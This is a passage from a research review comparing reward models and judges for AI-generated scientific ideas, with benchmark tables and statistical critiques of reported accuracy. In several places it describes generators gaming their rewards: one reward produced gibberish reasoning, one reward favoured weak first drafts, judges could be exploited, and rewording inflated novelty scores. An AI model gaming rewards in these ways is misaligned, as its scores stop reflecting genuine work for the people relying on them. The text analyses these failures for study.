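A scorer can compare a new idea with the method a paper used, instead of turning the paper into requirements. *MoRI* (Gu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives its generator a research background and a motivation, and has it reason from these to a method. The reward has two main parts.

The larger part, with a weight of 0.7, measures how similar the generated method is in meaning to the real one. The background given as input already resembles the real method, so the system subtracts the background's own similarity, and a generator that merely restates the background gains nothing. If the generated method has a similarity of 0.80 and the background 0.72, the gain is 0.08.

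The other part, with a weight of 0.3, measures whether the generator's reasoning makes the real method's text easier to predict. It counts only the quarter of words and word pieces that were hardest to predict, which tend to be technical details. If the reasoning raises the probability of a word from 5% to 20%, the gain is ln(0.20 / 0.05) = 1.39. The system averages these gains. When used alone, this reward led to ever longer reasoning that turned into gibberish.

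Gemini-2.5-Pro graded ideas for 83 held-out papers on a five-point scale, with related work to consult:

| Source of ideas | Novelty | Technical rigour | Feasibility | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRI | 3.31 | 3.16 | 3.11 | 3.19 |
| The same base model, trained only to imitate examples | 3.10 | 2.87 | 3.02 | 2.99 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 3.39 | 3.07 | 2.82 | 3.09 |
| The real papers | 3.63 | 3.69 | 3.44 | 3.58 |

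Three PhD researchers also scored 60 samples blind, giving MoRI 2.76, GPT-4o 1.75 and the real papers 3.29. They did not score MoRI's closest rivals, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and the imitation-trained model, so their ratings can't confirm that the special reward helped.

*DeepInnovator* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards progress between drafts. One model comments on each draft, and the generator revises it. A separate reward model is given the old draft, the new draft and the real paper's idea, and scores both drafts. The difference between the scores is the reward for that step. Because the comments and scores come from separate models, the generator can't earn reward just by echoing the comments.

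Rewarding progress also creates an incentive to start with a weak draft. If one series of drafts scores 3, 6 and 8 and another scores 7, 8 and 9, the first earns 3 + 2 = 5 and the second earns 1 + 1 = 2, although the second ends with the better idea. In practice, the final ideas still improved. Five language models chose them over the untrained model's ideas in 81% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the criterion.

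Three experts in each of law, education and biotechnology compared DeepInnovator's ideas with GPT-4o's. They preferred DeepInnovator's for novelty in 54%, 60% and 62% of cases, and for feasibility in 33%, 0% and 38%. Each percentage comes from 15 judgements or fewer, so the small lead in novelty could easily be chance. The deficit in feasibility is more convincing, especially since the language models also judged DeepInnovator's ideas less feasible.

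### A debate with a yes-or-no verdict

Partial credit for similarity lets a generator earn points by using the right vocabulary. *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives a reward of 1 if an idea matches the core method of the real paper and 0 if it doesn't. Two copies of a language model act as analysts. They break both ideas into their main components, compare them and challenge each other's conclusions, ignoring details such as datasets. A third copy reads the debate and gives the verdict.

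Seven experts labelled 177 examples to test possible judges. Precision is the share of approved ideas that really match, and recall is the share of matching ideas that the judge approves.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning, computed by an embedding model | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| One language model, one verdict | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 |

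The debate rejects 70% of the ideas it should approve. Salimi and colleagues accept this error rate because false approvals teach the generator to exploit the judge, while false rejections only slow its learning. The slowdown can be considerable. If 10% of a generator's ideas truly match, the judge approves 3% of all its ideas, and a group of eight has only a 22% chance of containing an approved one. The generator learns nothing from the other groups because all their rewards are 0.

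The perfect precision is also less certain than it looks. The reported accuracy and recall imply that about 56 of the 177 examples were real matches, so each run of the debate produced only about 17 approvals. A judge whose approvals were wrong 16% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 17 approvals. The researchers also used the same examples to choose among more than 50 prompting strategies, which makes a perfect result more likely.

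For the final test, PhD candidates supplied 30 open questions from their own research, and experts scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| | Untrained model | Trained model, best of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 2.83 | 3.43 |
| Feasibility | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Effectiveness | 2.93 | 3.38 |

The trained model wrote ten ideas per question and picked the one it rated most novel. The untrained model had no selection step, so some of the gain in novelty may come from selection. But in an automated comparison on conference papers, training alone raised novelty from 3.77 to 4.14, and selection added another 0.14.

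### Does rewarding similarity teach imitation?

A generator rewarded for matching published methods might learn to repeat what researchers have already done. Salimi and colleagues answer that language models detect similarity more reliably than novelty, so similarity makes a more dependable reward. Their generator receives only the research question, and they removed papers from before its knowledge cutoff, so it can't copy the published method and has to work out a good solution from the problem. Gu and colleagues similarly argue that rewarding the reasoning that leads to a method is different from training a model to reproduce the method's text, and they subtract the credit for copying the input.

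Some evidence supports this distinction. When Goel and colleagues trained a small model to imitate reference solutions, the share of rubric items it passed fell from 12.0% to 3.4%. The model copied the solutions' style, including their opening word, but ignored requirements stated in the goal. Reinforcement learning with rubrics raised the share to 29.7%. The reference solutions were vague summaries that passed only 24.1% of rubric items, so imitating better ones might have worked better. The experts' novelty scores for Salimi and colleagues' model are more direct evidence, because its open questions had no published answer to copy.

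These results address the concern about copying, but not the concern that the rewards penalize good alternatives. Suppose a paper improved digit reading by training on rotated images. A judge that looks for the same core method would give 1 to an idea about rotating images and 0 to one about averaging five copies, even though both raise accuracy. Over thousands of papers, the generator would learn which kinds of methods conferences usually accept for each kind of problem. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that their reward might favour ideas "structurally similar to existing, well-known literature".

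Rubrics leave more room for alternatives. Goel and colleagues instruct the grader to let a plan differ from the reference solution if its choices are valid and well justified. A requirement such as "works on handwriting from new writers" would allow rotation, averaging or pen strokes. But a rubric can contain parts of the original method. The tool-documentation rubric requires trial and error, which rules out a plan that corrects the documentation by analysing each tool's source code. The experts considered 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan. They rated the other 16% as, at best, design choices that a good plan could make differently, yet each counts as much towards the reward as a necessary item.

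## How accurate are learned judges of research ideas?

Developers usually test a scorer on material they collected themselves, so high accuracy may only mean that the test was easy. Xin and colleagues tested 23 existing scorers and their own reward model, IdeaReward, on the same 3,056 comparisons. In 2,507 of these, the scorer must pick the better of two ideas, and in the other 549, it ranks four. They used three standards to determine which ideas were better.

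| Standard | Comparisons | Where the ideas come from | Which idea in a pair is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 1,865 | Submissions to NeurIPS 2025, ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026, three machine-learning conferences | The one from the accepted paper, if its average review score is at least 0.5 higher |
| Citations | 1,091 | AI papers from January 2025 to July 2026 | The one whose paper gains citations at least twice as fast and has at least 30 |
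| Expert annotation | 100 | Conference submissions and six language models | The one that two AI researchers chose |

The citation standard compares citations per day because the papers differ in age. A paper with 40 citations after 50 days ranks above one with 48 after 120 days, since it gains 0.8 a day against 0.4. The two papers in a citation pair must appear within the same three months and cover very similar topics, and neither may cite the other. The two papers in a review pair come from the same conference and research area.

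### From papers to anonymous ideas

A finished paper reports its results, which nobody knows when choosing an idea. Xin and colleagues therefore had the language model GLM-5.2 summarize each paper in five fields: title, research question, motivation, method and experiment plan. The model then rewrote the summary as a proposal for future work, without results or authors, and replaced any names the authors had coined with plain descriptions. Summaries went back for repair if automatic checks found leftover names, phrases from the original title or reports of results.

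Some hindsight remains in the benchmark's summaries of ideas. One states that "it can be proven" that the usual training objective fails under certain conditions, which sounds like a finding of the paper. Another specifies a dataset of exactly 36,537 heartbeats from 48 patients. The first comes from a strongly accepted paper and the second from a strongly rejected one, so such details don't obviously favour accepted or rejected papers. But they make these ideas more finished than most generated ideas.

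Review outcomes and citations are also imperfect measures of an idea's quality, because conferences reject good ideas for poor execution and researchers cite papers for many reasons besides the idea. To see how much this matters, two annotators ranked the anonymous summaries in 200 comparisons. Their first choice matched the paper's outcome 84.5% of the time overall, with rates of 88% for review pairs and 84% for citation pairs. Before discussing their disagreements, they had agreed on the first choice 80.5% of the time.

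This is good evidence that the summaries contain enough information to predict outcomes well, but the check used only 50 review pairs, so the 88% has a margin of error of about 9 points. Both annotators are AI researchers, and they may have recognized some well-known papers even without the papers' names.

### Training on three kinds of pairs

IdeaReward's 19,670 training pairs include 8,697 from conference reviews and 5,487 from citations. None of the papers behind them appear in the benchmark, and they come from earlier conferences and months than the benchmark's papers, so the benchmark tests whether the model can predict verdicts on research newer than its training data.

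The other 5,486 pairs are artificial. In 1,272 of them, a language model weakened one idea's novelty, feasibility, significance or clarity. Another 1,271 compare an idea from a strong language model with one from a weak model, and in 826, a human idea is assumed to be better than a machine-written one. The language model GPT-5.6-Sol picked the winner in 1,736 pairs, about 9% of the training data.

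Xin and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula to train two versions of IdeaReward, one from Llama 3.1 and one from Qwen3, each with 8 billion parameters. IdeaReward scores each idea separately, so it can rank seven ideas in seven readings. A judge that compares two ideas at a time, such as Tong and colleagues' Scientific Judge, needs 21 comparisons to cover every pair.

### How the scorers compare

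The table shows the percentage of pairs each scorer got right, with half credit for ties.

| Scorer | Review pairs | Citation pairs | Human idea against machine idea | Two machine ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight general reward models (range) | 48.4–51.9 | 43.7–50.8 | 8–41 | 43–78 |
| Qwen3.8-27B as a judge | 62.8 | 57.6 | 81 | 91 |
| GPT-5.5 as a judge | 58.0 | 58.8 | 79 | 82 |
| Scientific Judge | 51.6 | 60.6 | 20 | 52 |
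| IdeaReward (Llama version) | 67.3 | 70.3 | 100 | 91 |
| IdeaReward (Qwen version) | 67.8 | 72.4 | 98 | 94 |

The general reward models, built for chatbot answers, did no better than guessing at predicting reviews or citations. When one idea came from a person and the other from a language model, they usually chose the machine-written idea even though the experts had chosen the human one. A laboratory that used such a model to compare its own proposals with generated ones would do worse than choosing at random.

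Among the earlier scorers, Qwen3.8-27B did best on reviews with 62.8%, and Scientific Judge did best on citations with 60.6%. Evaluation systems with several steps or web searches did not reliably beat a plain prompt. Some of the judges' errors come from coarse ratings. Language models that had to answer in whole numbers often gave both ideas the same rating, in 40% of pairs or more. A judge that ties on half of the pairs and scores 58% overall is right on 66% of the pairs it does separate. A finer scale might help such a judge, unless it ties because it can't tell the ideas apart.

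While developing the benchmark, Xin and colleagues tested a crude rule that chooses the proposal with more baselines, the existing methods to be compared with the new one. On reviews, the rule picked the accepted paper 57% of the time, nearly matching GPT-5.5, but it was right on only 44% of citation pairs. Longer proposals had no advantage on either standard. So a scorer can get several points above chance on reviews by favouring experiment plans that look thorough, without judging the idea itself.

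IdeaReward beat the best earlier scorer by 5 points on reviews and almost 12 on citations. The test used 1,580 review pairs and 827 citation pairs, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Familiarity probably explains part of it, because only IdeaReward had trained on summaries made this way. InnoEval, which searches papers, websites and code and may be IdeaReward's strongest rival, is missing from the table. Xin and colleagues ran it on only a sample because it used about 60 times as many tokens per idea as a plain GLM-5.2 judge. It got 66% of 50 review pairs right, too few pairs to tell it apart from IdeaReward, and 51% of 50 citation pairs.

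Picking the best of four ideas is closer to the choice a laboratory faces. IdeaReward's best version picked the top idea in 42% of the sets, both when ideas were ranked by reviews and when they were ranked by citations. Guessing would give 25%. The best earlier scorers reached 37% on reviews and 34% on citations. Most of the earlier scorers could separate the worst submissions from ordinary rejected ones but had trouble ranking the better ideas, so they are more useful for discarding bad proposals than for finding the best one.

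IdeaReward's near-perfect results on pairs of human and machine ideas may partly reflect a preference for human authors, since its training often treated the human idea as better. Xin and colleagues checked this with 60 pairs in which the machine-written idea was better. A scorer that always preferred human authors would get none of them right. The Qwen version got 77% right and the Llama version about 72%, so they do more than detect authorship, but the drop from 98% and 100% on the earlier pairs suggests that authorship still influences them.

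The last column of the table matters more for a laboratory that only compares machine-written ideas. That column covers only 50 pairs, too few to distinguish the Qwen version's 94% from Qwen3.8-27B's 91%. The pairs may also be easy, since many compare models of very different ability.

### Choosing one idea from seven

Xin and colleagues also tested IdeaReward on best-of-N selection. For each of 60 research topics, GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek-v4-pro wrote seven ideas. Four scorers each picked one, and two experts compared IdeaReward's pick with each of the other scorers' picks. Identical picks and ideas of similar quality counted as ties.

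| IdeaReward's pick against the pick of | Better | Worse | Tied | Share of untied comparisons won | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B-Reward, a general reward model | 31 | 7 | 22 | 81.6% | 0.0001 |
| GLM-5.2 | 22 | 10 | 28 | 68.8% | 0.050 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 11 | 30 | 63.3% | 0.20 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the two scorers were equally good. Only the first difference is clearly significant. The result against GLM-5.2 is at the usual threshold of 0.05, and the one against GPT-5.5 is not significant. If IdeaReward's true win rate against GPT-5.5 is 63%, the experiment would need roughly 110 untied comparisons, instead of 30, to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. In half of the topics, the choice between IdeaReward and GPT-5.5 made no difference that the experts could see, and nobody carried out the selected ideas.

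### Why Scientific Judge did so much worse

Tong and colleagues measured 82.7% accuracy for Scientific Judge on citations and 88.5% on review scores. Xin and colleagues measured 60.6% and 51.6%, but the two groups' tests differ in several ways.

| | Scientific Judge's own tests | IdeaReward's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Real titles, abstracts and dates | Anonymous summaries without results, all with the same date |
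| Gap in citation pairs | Winner has at least twice as many citations and leads by at least 32 | Winner gains citations at least twice as fast and has at least 30 |
| Gap in review pairs | Median of 6.1 points | At least 0.5 points |
| Credit | Only if right in both orders, so guessing gives about 25% | For one verdict, so guessing gives 50% |

The scoring rule can't explain the drop, because it made Scientific Judge's own test harder. If the judge chose correctly in both orders for 82.7% of pairs, its accuracy on single verdicts must have been between 82.7% and 91.4%. Measured by single verdicts, the drop on citations is therefore at least 22 points.

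The size of the gap probably explains much of the difference on reviews, since many pairs in the new benchmark have much smaller gaps than Tong and colleagues' pairs. This explanation is weaker for citations because the minimum gaps are similar, though the typical gaps could still differ.

For citations, the input format is the more likely cause. Xin and colleagues joined the fields of each summary into a substitute abstract, which only loosely resembles Scientific Judge's training data and lacks the results and product names that the judge could use in real abstracts. The summaries do contain useful information, since IdeaReward reached 72.4% with them, but Scientific Judge may not have learned to find it. The new benchmark also matches topics more closely, which may have removed a cue that the judge relied on.

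These explanations are conjecture, because the two tests differ in several ways. Running Scientific Judge on the original abstracts of the benchmark's papers would show how much of the drop comes from the format.

### What does 68% accuracy buy?

Pairwise accuracy doesn't directly show how much better a selected idea will be. A simple model can convert one into the other. Assume that the true quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, that the scores do too, and that the correlation between them is ρ. A ρ of 0 means the scores contain no information about quality, and a ρ of 1 means they rank the ideas perfectly. For two ideas chosen at random,

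accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

and therefore ρ = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2)). An accuracy of 67.8% gives ρ = sin(π × 0.178) = 0.53.

The highest of seven random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.35 standard deviations above the mean. When a scorer picks the best of seven ideas, the chosen idea's score will therefore be about 1.35 standard deviations above average. Its expected quality is only ρ times as far above average, because part of its high score is luck.

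| Scorer | Pairwise accuracy | ρ | Expected gain from picking the best of seven, in standard deviations of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Best earlier scorer, reviews | 62.8% | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| IdeaReward, reviews | 67.8% | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| IdeaReward, citations | 72.4% | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Perfect judge | 100% | 1 | 1.35 |

Suppose a generator's digit-reading ideas reach 91% accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the scorers predicted digit-reading accuracy as well as they predict reviews, the best earlier scorer, with 62.8% accuracy on reviews, would pick an idea that reaches about 92.1%. IdeaReward would pick one that reaches 92.4%, and a perfect judge would pick one that reaches 93.7%. A mediocre scorer is worth using when it costs almost nothing, but the best earlier scorer would miss over half of the possible gain.

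Generating more ideas can make up for a weak scorer, but the number needed rises sharply as accuracy falls. A scorer with 67.8% accuracy would need about 110 ideas to match a perfect judge choosing from seven, and one with 62.8% accuracy would need more than 2,000. These figures assume that every idea is an independent draw, so a generator that keeps repeating itself would need even more.

The gains in the table are probably too high, because the formula applies to random pairs and Xin and colleagues chose pairs that differ clearly. The effect of this selection is unknown, but suppose their rules had kept only the half of all pairs with the largest differences in quality. Then an accuracy of 67.8% would correspond to a ρ of about 0.35, and the expected gain would fall from 0.72 to 0.47. The same scorer would be right only about 61% of the time on random pairs.

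The gain also depends on how much the candidates vary in quality. Seven ideas from one model on one topic may be about equally good, in which case even a perfect choice among them achieves little.

### Predicting what interests research leaders

Reviews and citations arrive after the research is done, but a scientist can say immediately whether an idea seems worth thinking about. *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026) collected such reactions on a large scale. Its system, SciMuse, used GPT-4 to propose projects that combined the work of two research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society. One of the two then rated the project from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting), without knowing who the other was.

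The 110 leaders gave 4,451 ratings, with an average of 2.40. The most common rating was 1, and 24.9% of the ideas received a 4 or 5. In a small comparison involving six of the leaders, ideas that PhD students wrote in ten minutes each did about as well as GPT-4's.

Gu and Krenn then tried to predict which of 2,996 ideas had received a 4 or 5. In one method, they asked a language model which of two ideas the rater would find more interesting, repeated this tens of thousands of times, and ranked the ideas from its answers with the Elo system from chess. They gave the model the titles of the researchers' recent papers but none of the ratings. In the other method, they trained a small neural network on ratings. Its only inputs were 25 measures of how often an idea's two main concepts appear in the literature, how they are connected and how often researchers cite them.

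| Method | Chance of ranking a high-rated idea above a lower-rated one | Share of its top five ideas that were rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.4% | 45.8% |
| Neural network | 63.2% | 49.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.4% | 41.0% |
| Random order | 50% | About 24% |

The middle column is a form of pairwise accuracy, so it can be compared with the results for reviews, which are in the same range. Gu and Krenn call the signal "weak, but non-negligible", and it is enough to roughly double the share of interesting ideas at the top of the list. The neural network was less accurate than GPT-4o overall but slightly better at the top of the list, so the scorer with the highest pairwise accuracy isn't always the best one for choosing a few ideas.

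Some of the network's success may come from learning about the raters instead of the ideas. Gu and Krenn divided the ratings at random, so the same leader's ratings could appear in both the training and the test data. The network could also have learned which fields have generous raters. The leaders preferred projects close to their own research, which a general measure of quality should not reward. All 110 leaders worked for one organization, 104 of them at natural-science institutes, and 41% of those invited took part.

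The ratings also conflict with predicted citations. For a third of the ideas, SciMuse gave GPT-4 a pair of concepts that another neural network predicted would lead to highly cited work. These ideas averaged a rating of 2.35, compared with 2.45 for ideas from random pairs, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. Concepts that were already highly cited raised an idea's predicted citations but tended to lower its rating. A scorer trained on citations and one trained on scientists' interest could therefore each predict its own target accurately and still recommend different ideas.

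## Can a machine measure whether an idea is new?

Citations, reviews and expert interest all depend partly on whether an idea is new, but none of them measures newness separately. Many idea-generating systems therefore compute a novelty score as well, and use it to reject or reward ideas. "New" can mean at least four things:

- An idea is new to the system if the search or model hasn't produced it before. Training on rotated copies is new to the laboratory in its first round, although researchers have done it for decades.
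- An idea is absent from the literature if nobody has published it. Rotating every image by exactly 7.3 degrees may well qualify.
- An idea surprises an expert if the expert didn't expect it. This depends on the expert, who may simply be surprised that nobody has tried something so easy.
- An idea is not obvious if a competent researcher who knew the earlier work would probably not have thought of it. The 7.3-degree rotation fails this test.

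A computer can check the first two against a record of earlier ideas, but the last two depend on what people know and expect. Even absence from the literature depends on which literature the scorer consults. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) starts from the principle that a paper is novel only relative to some body of earlier work.

### Distance between texts

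An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity, with 1 for the same direction. The idea generator in *MindFlow* (2026) measures novelty as one minus the average similarity to earlier texts:

novelty = 1 − (cos(e, r₁) + … + cos(e, rₙ)) / n

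Here e is the idea's vector and r₁ to rₙ are the vectors of the n earlier texts. Suppose the literature on reading digits consists of three papers, the first about rotated copies. The similarities below are invented.

| Idea | Similarity to the three papers | Average | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on slightly rotated copies of each image | 0.95, 0.50, 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Augment every sample with its orbit under small planar rotations | 0.65, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
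| Work out the order of the pen strokes and classify that | 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The second idea is the first one in mathematical language, but it gets the highest novelty score of the three.

Averaging also hides close matches, because one identical paper in a collection of a thousand would barely change the average. *LigBench* (2026) therefore gives the closest paper a weight of 0.6 and the average a weight of 0.4. In the example, the plainly worded copy now stands out with a weighted similarity of 0.81, but the reworded copy (0.57) still looks slightly newer than the pen strokes (0.58).

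Style can affect the distances a great deal. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) avoids comparing ideas from different families of language models, because the choice of model typically affects the distance more than the idea does. Ideas in crowded fields such as language processing also look less novel than ideas in sparse ones such as quantum biology, according to the survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025). Some measures correct for this by comparing how isolated an idea is with how isolated its neighbours are.

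### Why random noise is improbable but uninteresting

A language model assigns a probability to every text, so a system could also reward ideas for being improbable. However, a generator rewarded for improbability alone would learn to write gibberish, because gibberish is less probable than sensible text. The surprise of a text, in bits, is −log₂ of its probability. Twenty letters picked at random have a probability of 1 in 26²⁰, which is 94 bits. A sensible phrase of the same length might have about 30 bits, because the model can predict much of it.

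Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, rejects this notion of surprise. A robot watching a screen of random dots receives data that it can never predict, and a robot in a dark room receives data that it can predict perfectly. Neither has anything to learn. Schmidhuber proposes rewarding compression progress, which is the number of bits an observer saves by finding a shorter description of its data. The figures in this example are illustrative:

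| 1,000 binary digits | Bits needed before learning | Bits needed after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Coin flips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| The square root of 2, when the observer first spots the rule | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| The same digits, seen again | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Coin flips stay at 1,000 bits because they contain no rule to find. The square root of 2 is rewarding only while the observer is learning the rule. Schmidhuber's own example of progress is Newton's law of gravity, a short formula that replaces long records of falling apples and other objects.

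Compression progress gives a precise meaning to "new to the system", but it is hard to apply to a written proposal. The improvement in compression would come from data the experiment hasn't produced yet, so a scorer would have to predict how much the system will learn from the results.

### Rewarding new behaviour

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, used novelty to guide an evolutionary search and ignored the goal. They argued that scoring progress can lead a search into dead ends. To escape a Chinese finger trap, for example, a person has to push both fingers further in before they come out, and a score that rewarded pulling them apart would discourage that first step. Their method, novelty search, rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes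 the reward as the candidate's average distance in behaviour from its k nearest neighbours. An archive of past behaviours can keep the search from revisiting them.

Novelty search got simulated robots through a maze in significantly fewer attempts than a search that rewarded closeness to the goal. On a second task, it evolved two-legged walkers that went significantly further.

Novelty search compares behaviour, so rewording an idea doesn't make it count as new. Suppose the laboratory defines a digit-reading program's behaviour as the set of images it misreads. Two differently written versions of the rotation program would misread much the same images and count as near duplicates. The pen-stroke program would get a high reward at 88% accuracy if it made different mistakes, but so would a program that guesses at random, since it makes new mistakes every time. This is consistent with *Exploring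 Promising Stepping Stones*, which acknowledges that novelty search gets lost when the range of possible behaviours is unrestricted. Novelty search also has to run every candidate, so it can't score an untested proposal.

### What text-based measures detect

Liu and Zhai's test for untested proposals needs no human novelty ratings. They score a paper against a set of earlier papers, change the set, and check whether the score moves in the right direction. For example, adding a copy of the paper to the set should lower the novelty score, and replacing the set with papers from a distant field should raise it.

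They tested ten systems on topics in AI research. The table shows how often four of the systems responded correctly. The first measures the embedding distance from a paper to the nearest earlier paper. NovaScore breaks a paper into small claims and checks each one against earlier work. The AI Scientist judge, a language model, searches the literature before giving a yes-or-no verdict. RAG-Novelty, also a language model, rates a paper from 1 to 10 using retrieved papers as reference.

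| Change to the earlier papers | Nearest paper | NovaScore | AI Scientist judge | RAG-Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy | 100% | 73% | 70% | 28% |
| Add a paraphrase | 99% | 49% | 73% | 26% |
| Spread a quarter of the paper's claims over several earlier papers | 66% | 43% | 50% | 24% |
| Switch to a distant field | 100% | 46% | 89% | 29% |
| Replace the newest earlier papers with ones published afterwards | 42% | 31% | 40% | 17% |

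The embedding measure, which takes little compute, did best in every row of the table. It also detected paraphrases, although a system could pass that test if its score fell at all, even by less than for an exact copy. No system reliably detected when later papers had incorporated a paper's contribution.

Novelty scores handled real disputes about novelty much less well than copies. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which a conference reviewer had named an earlier paper as a reason to doubt a submission's novelty. Adding the named paper to the comparison set lowered the nearest-paper score in only 25% of cases, because this score changes only if the added paper is the closest, and the named paper typically ranked eighth. NovaScore did no better, rising as often as it fell.

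RAG-Novelty failed nearly all of these tests, but its scores correlated better with reviewers' novelty scores than those of any other system tested, reaching 0.69 for technical novelty. The correlation was still 0.68 when Liu and Zhai replaced the information retrieved about each paper with information for another paper chosen at random. The correlation disappeared when they looked only at accepted papers. RAG-Novelty's scores apparently tracked the quality of the papers, and reviewers tend to call good papers novel. A scorer's ratings can therefore correlate well with human novelty ratings even if it doesn't compare the idea with anything.

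### Asking a language model for a rating

The same problem may affect RINoBench, a collection of 1,381 research ideas with novelty scores from 1 to 5, because those scores also come from conference reviews. A model receives an idea and related papers, then scores the idea and explains the score. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) tested six models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The next table uses F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that is high only if a model finds most of the ideas with a given score and is usually right when it gives that score.

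| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 12.1 | 41.6 | 31.9 | 0 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3.0 | 48.3 | 24.3 | 0 | 15.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B, with a probe | 18.2 | 19.8 | 28.9 | 33.5 | 25.4 | 25.2 |

Opus 4.5 had the best average of the six models, but neither it nor GPT-5.4 correctly identified any idea at either end of the scale. Most of the six models' ratings were 3 or 4. A scorer like this is little use for finding the most original idea or rejecting a copy. It is also a poor reward for training, because a GRPO group in which every idea gets a 3 provides no training signal.

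The models' explanations were better than their scores. They mentioned 65% to 80% of the overlaps with earlier work that the human experts had listed. Schopf and colleagues concluded that the models had more information about an idea's novelty than their ratings reflected. They therefore had open models reason about an idea without giving a score, and stopped them when the reasoning ended. A simple classifier, called a probe, then predicted the novelty score from the model's internal state. The model received this prediction in words and wrote an explanation to match it.

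The probe raised the average F1 by 22.3% over the best alternative for each model. Some of this improvement may come from the human scores used to train the classifier, although fine-tuning the same models on human scores helped less. An F1 of 25 is still low. The method also requires access to a model's internal state, which companies rarely give for their strongest models. Today's best models are newer than those tested and may rate novelty better.

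### Asking which of two ideas is newer

Asking a judge to compare two ideas prevents it from giving middling scores, but its verdict can depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* paired conference papers that reviewers had praised for originality with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in a single attempt. One prompt stated that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked the judge which was which. Another didn't mention reviewers and asked only which idea was novel. Switching to the second prompt lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs.

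The benchmark assumes that the published idea in each pair is the newer one, and an expert who checked 30 pairs agreed every time. Even if this assumption were wrong, the instability would remain a problem, because two conflicting verdicts on the same pair can't both be right. The researchers also used judges to compare pairs of idea generators. Changing the prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average, and changed the stronger generator's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points. When a developer reports that a new system has more novel ideas, part of that result may come from the wording of the prompt.

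Whether a machine's judgments agree with those of experts is a separate problem. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) compared research questions from published papers with questions that GPT-5.5 wrote from the same background papers. Two experts and two language models judged which question in each of 50 pairs was less obvious.

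| Evaluator | Published question less obvious | GPT-5.5's question less obvious | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 39 | 7 | 4 |
| Second expert | 28 | 19 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 9 | 26 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 41 | 5 |

The experts agreed with each other on 60% of the pairs and with the language models on 22% to 40%. GPT-5.5's entry was the best of five attempts, which may have inflated its results with the models, but it still lost with both experts. Two experts are too few to measure the gap precisely.

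The experts described many of GPT-5.5's questions as narrow, meaning that they proposed a small change to one of the background papers. Embedding distance would not have caught this, because the published questions were closer to the background papers than GPT-5.5's were. Where there was one background paper, the average similarity was 0.61 for the published questions and 0.59 for GPT-5.5's. Asking Gemini directly about narrowness worked better, even though Gemini had rated GPT-5.5's questions higher despite this being their main weakness. When the researchers asked it to rate how tightly each question was tied to a single source, on a scale from 0 to 3, the published questions averaged 0.47 and GPT-5.5's averaged 1.35.

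### Does searching the literature help?

A model can't know about a paper that appeared after its training, so many systems retrieve related papers before judging whether an idea is new. Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025) describe one such system, the Idea Novelty Checker, in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*. It collects papers that match keywords or passages, uses embeddings to discard the less relevant ones, and has a language model rank the rest by how closely they match particular aspects of the idea. A language model then compares the idea with the top papers, guided by expert-labelled examples. The checker agreed with experts about 13% more than existing methods did.

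*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* reports less encouraging results. Even the cheapest plain prompt it tested scored 8 to 29 points higher than the Idea Novelty Checker and the AI Scientist's checker, at as little as one thirty-second of the cost. Retrieved papers sometimes misled the judge. One judge correctly rated a combination of two concepts as novel, but after receiving separate papers on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients.

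Yu and colleagues built a panel of judges that rates a method's novelty after retrieving earlier work. Its scores correlated only at 0.39 with expert ratings of 98 proposals, even though the team had used the same proposals to choose the panel's settings. Much higher correlations may not be achievable, because experts agree so little with each other. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) analyzed 98 ideas and found that two experts gave the same novelty score on a ten-point scale only 19.6% of the time, and came within one point of each other 49.1% of the time.

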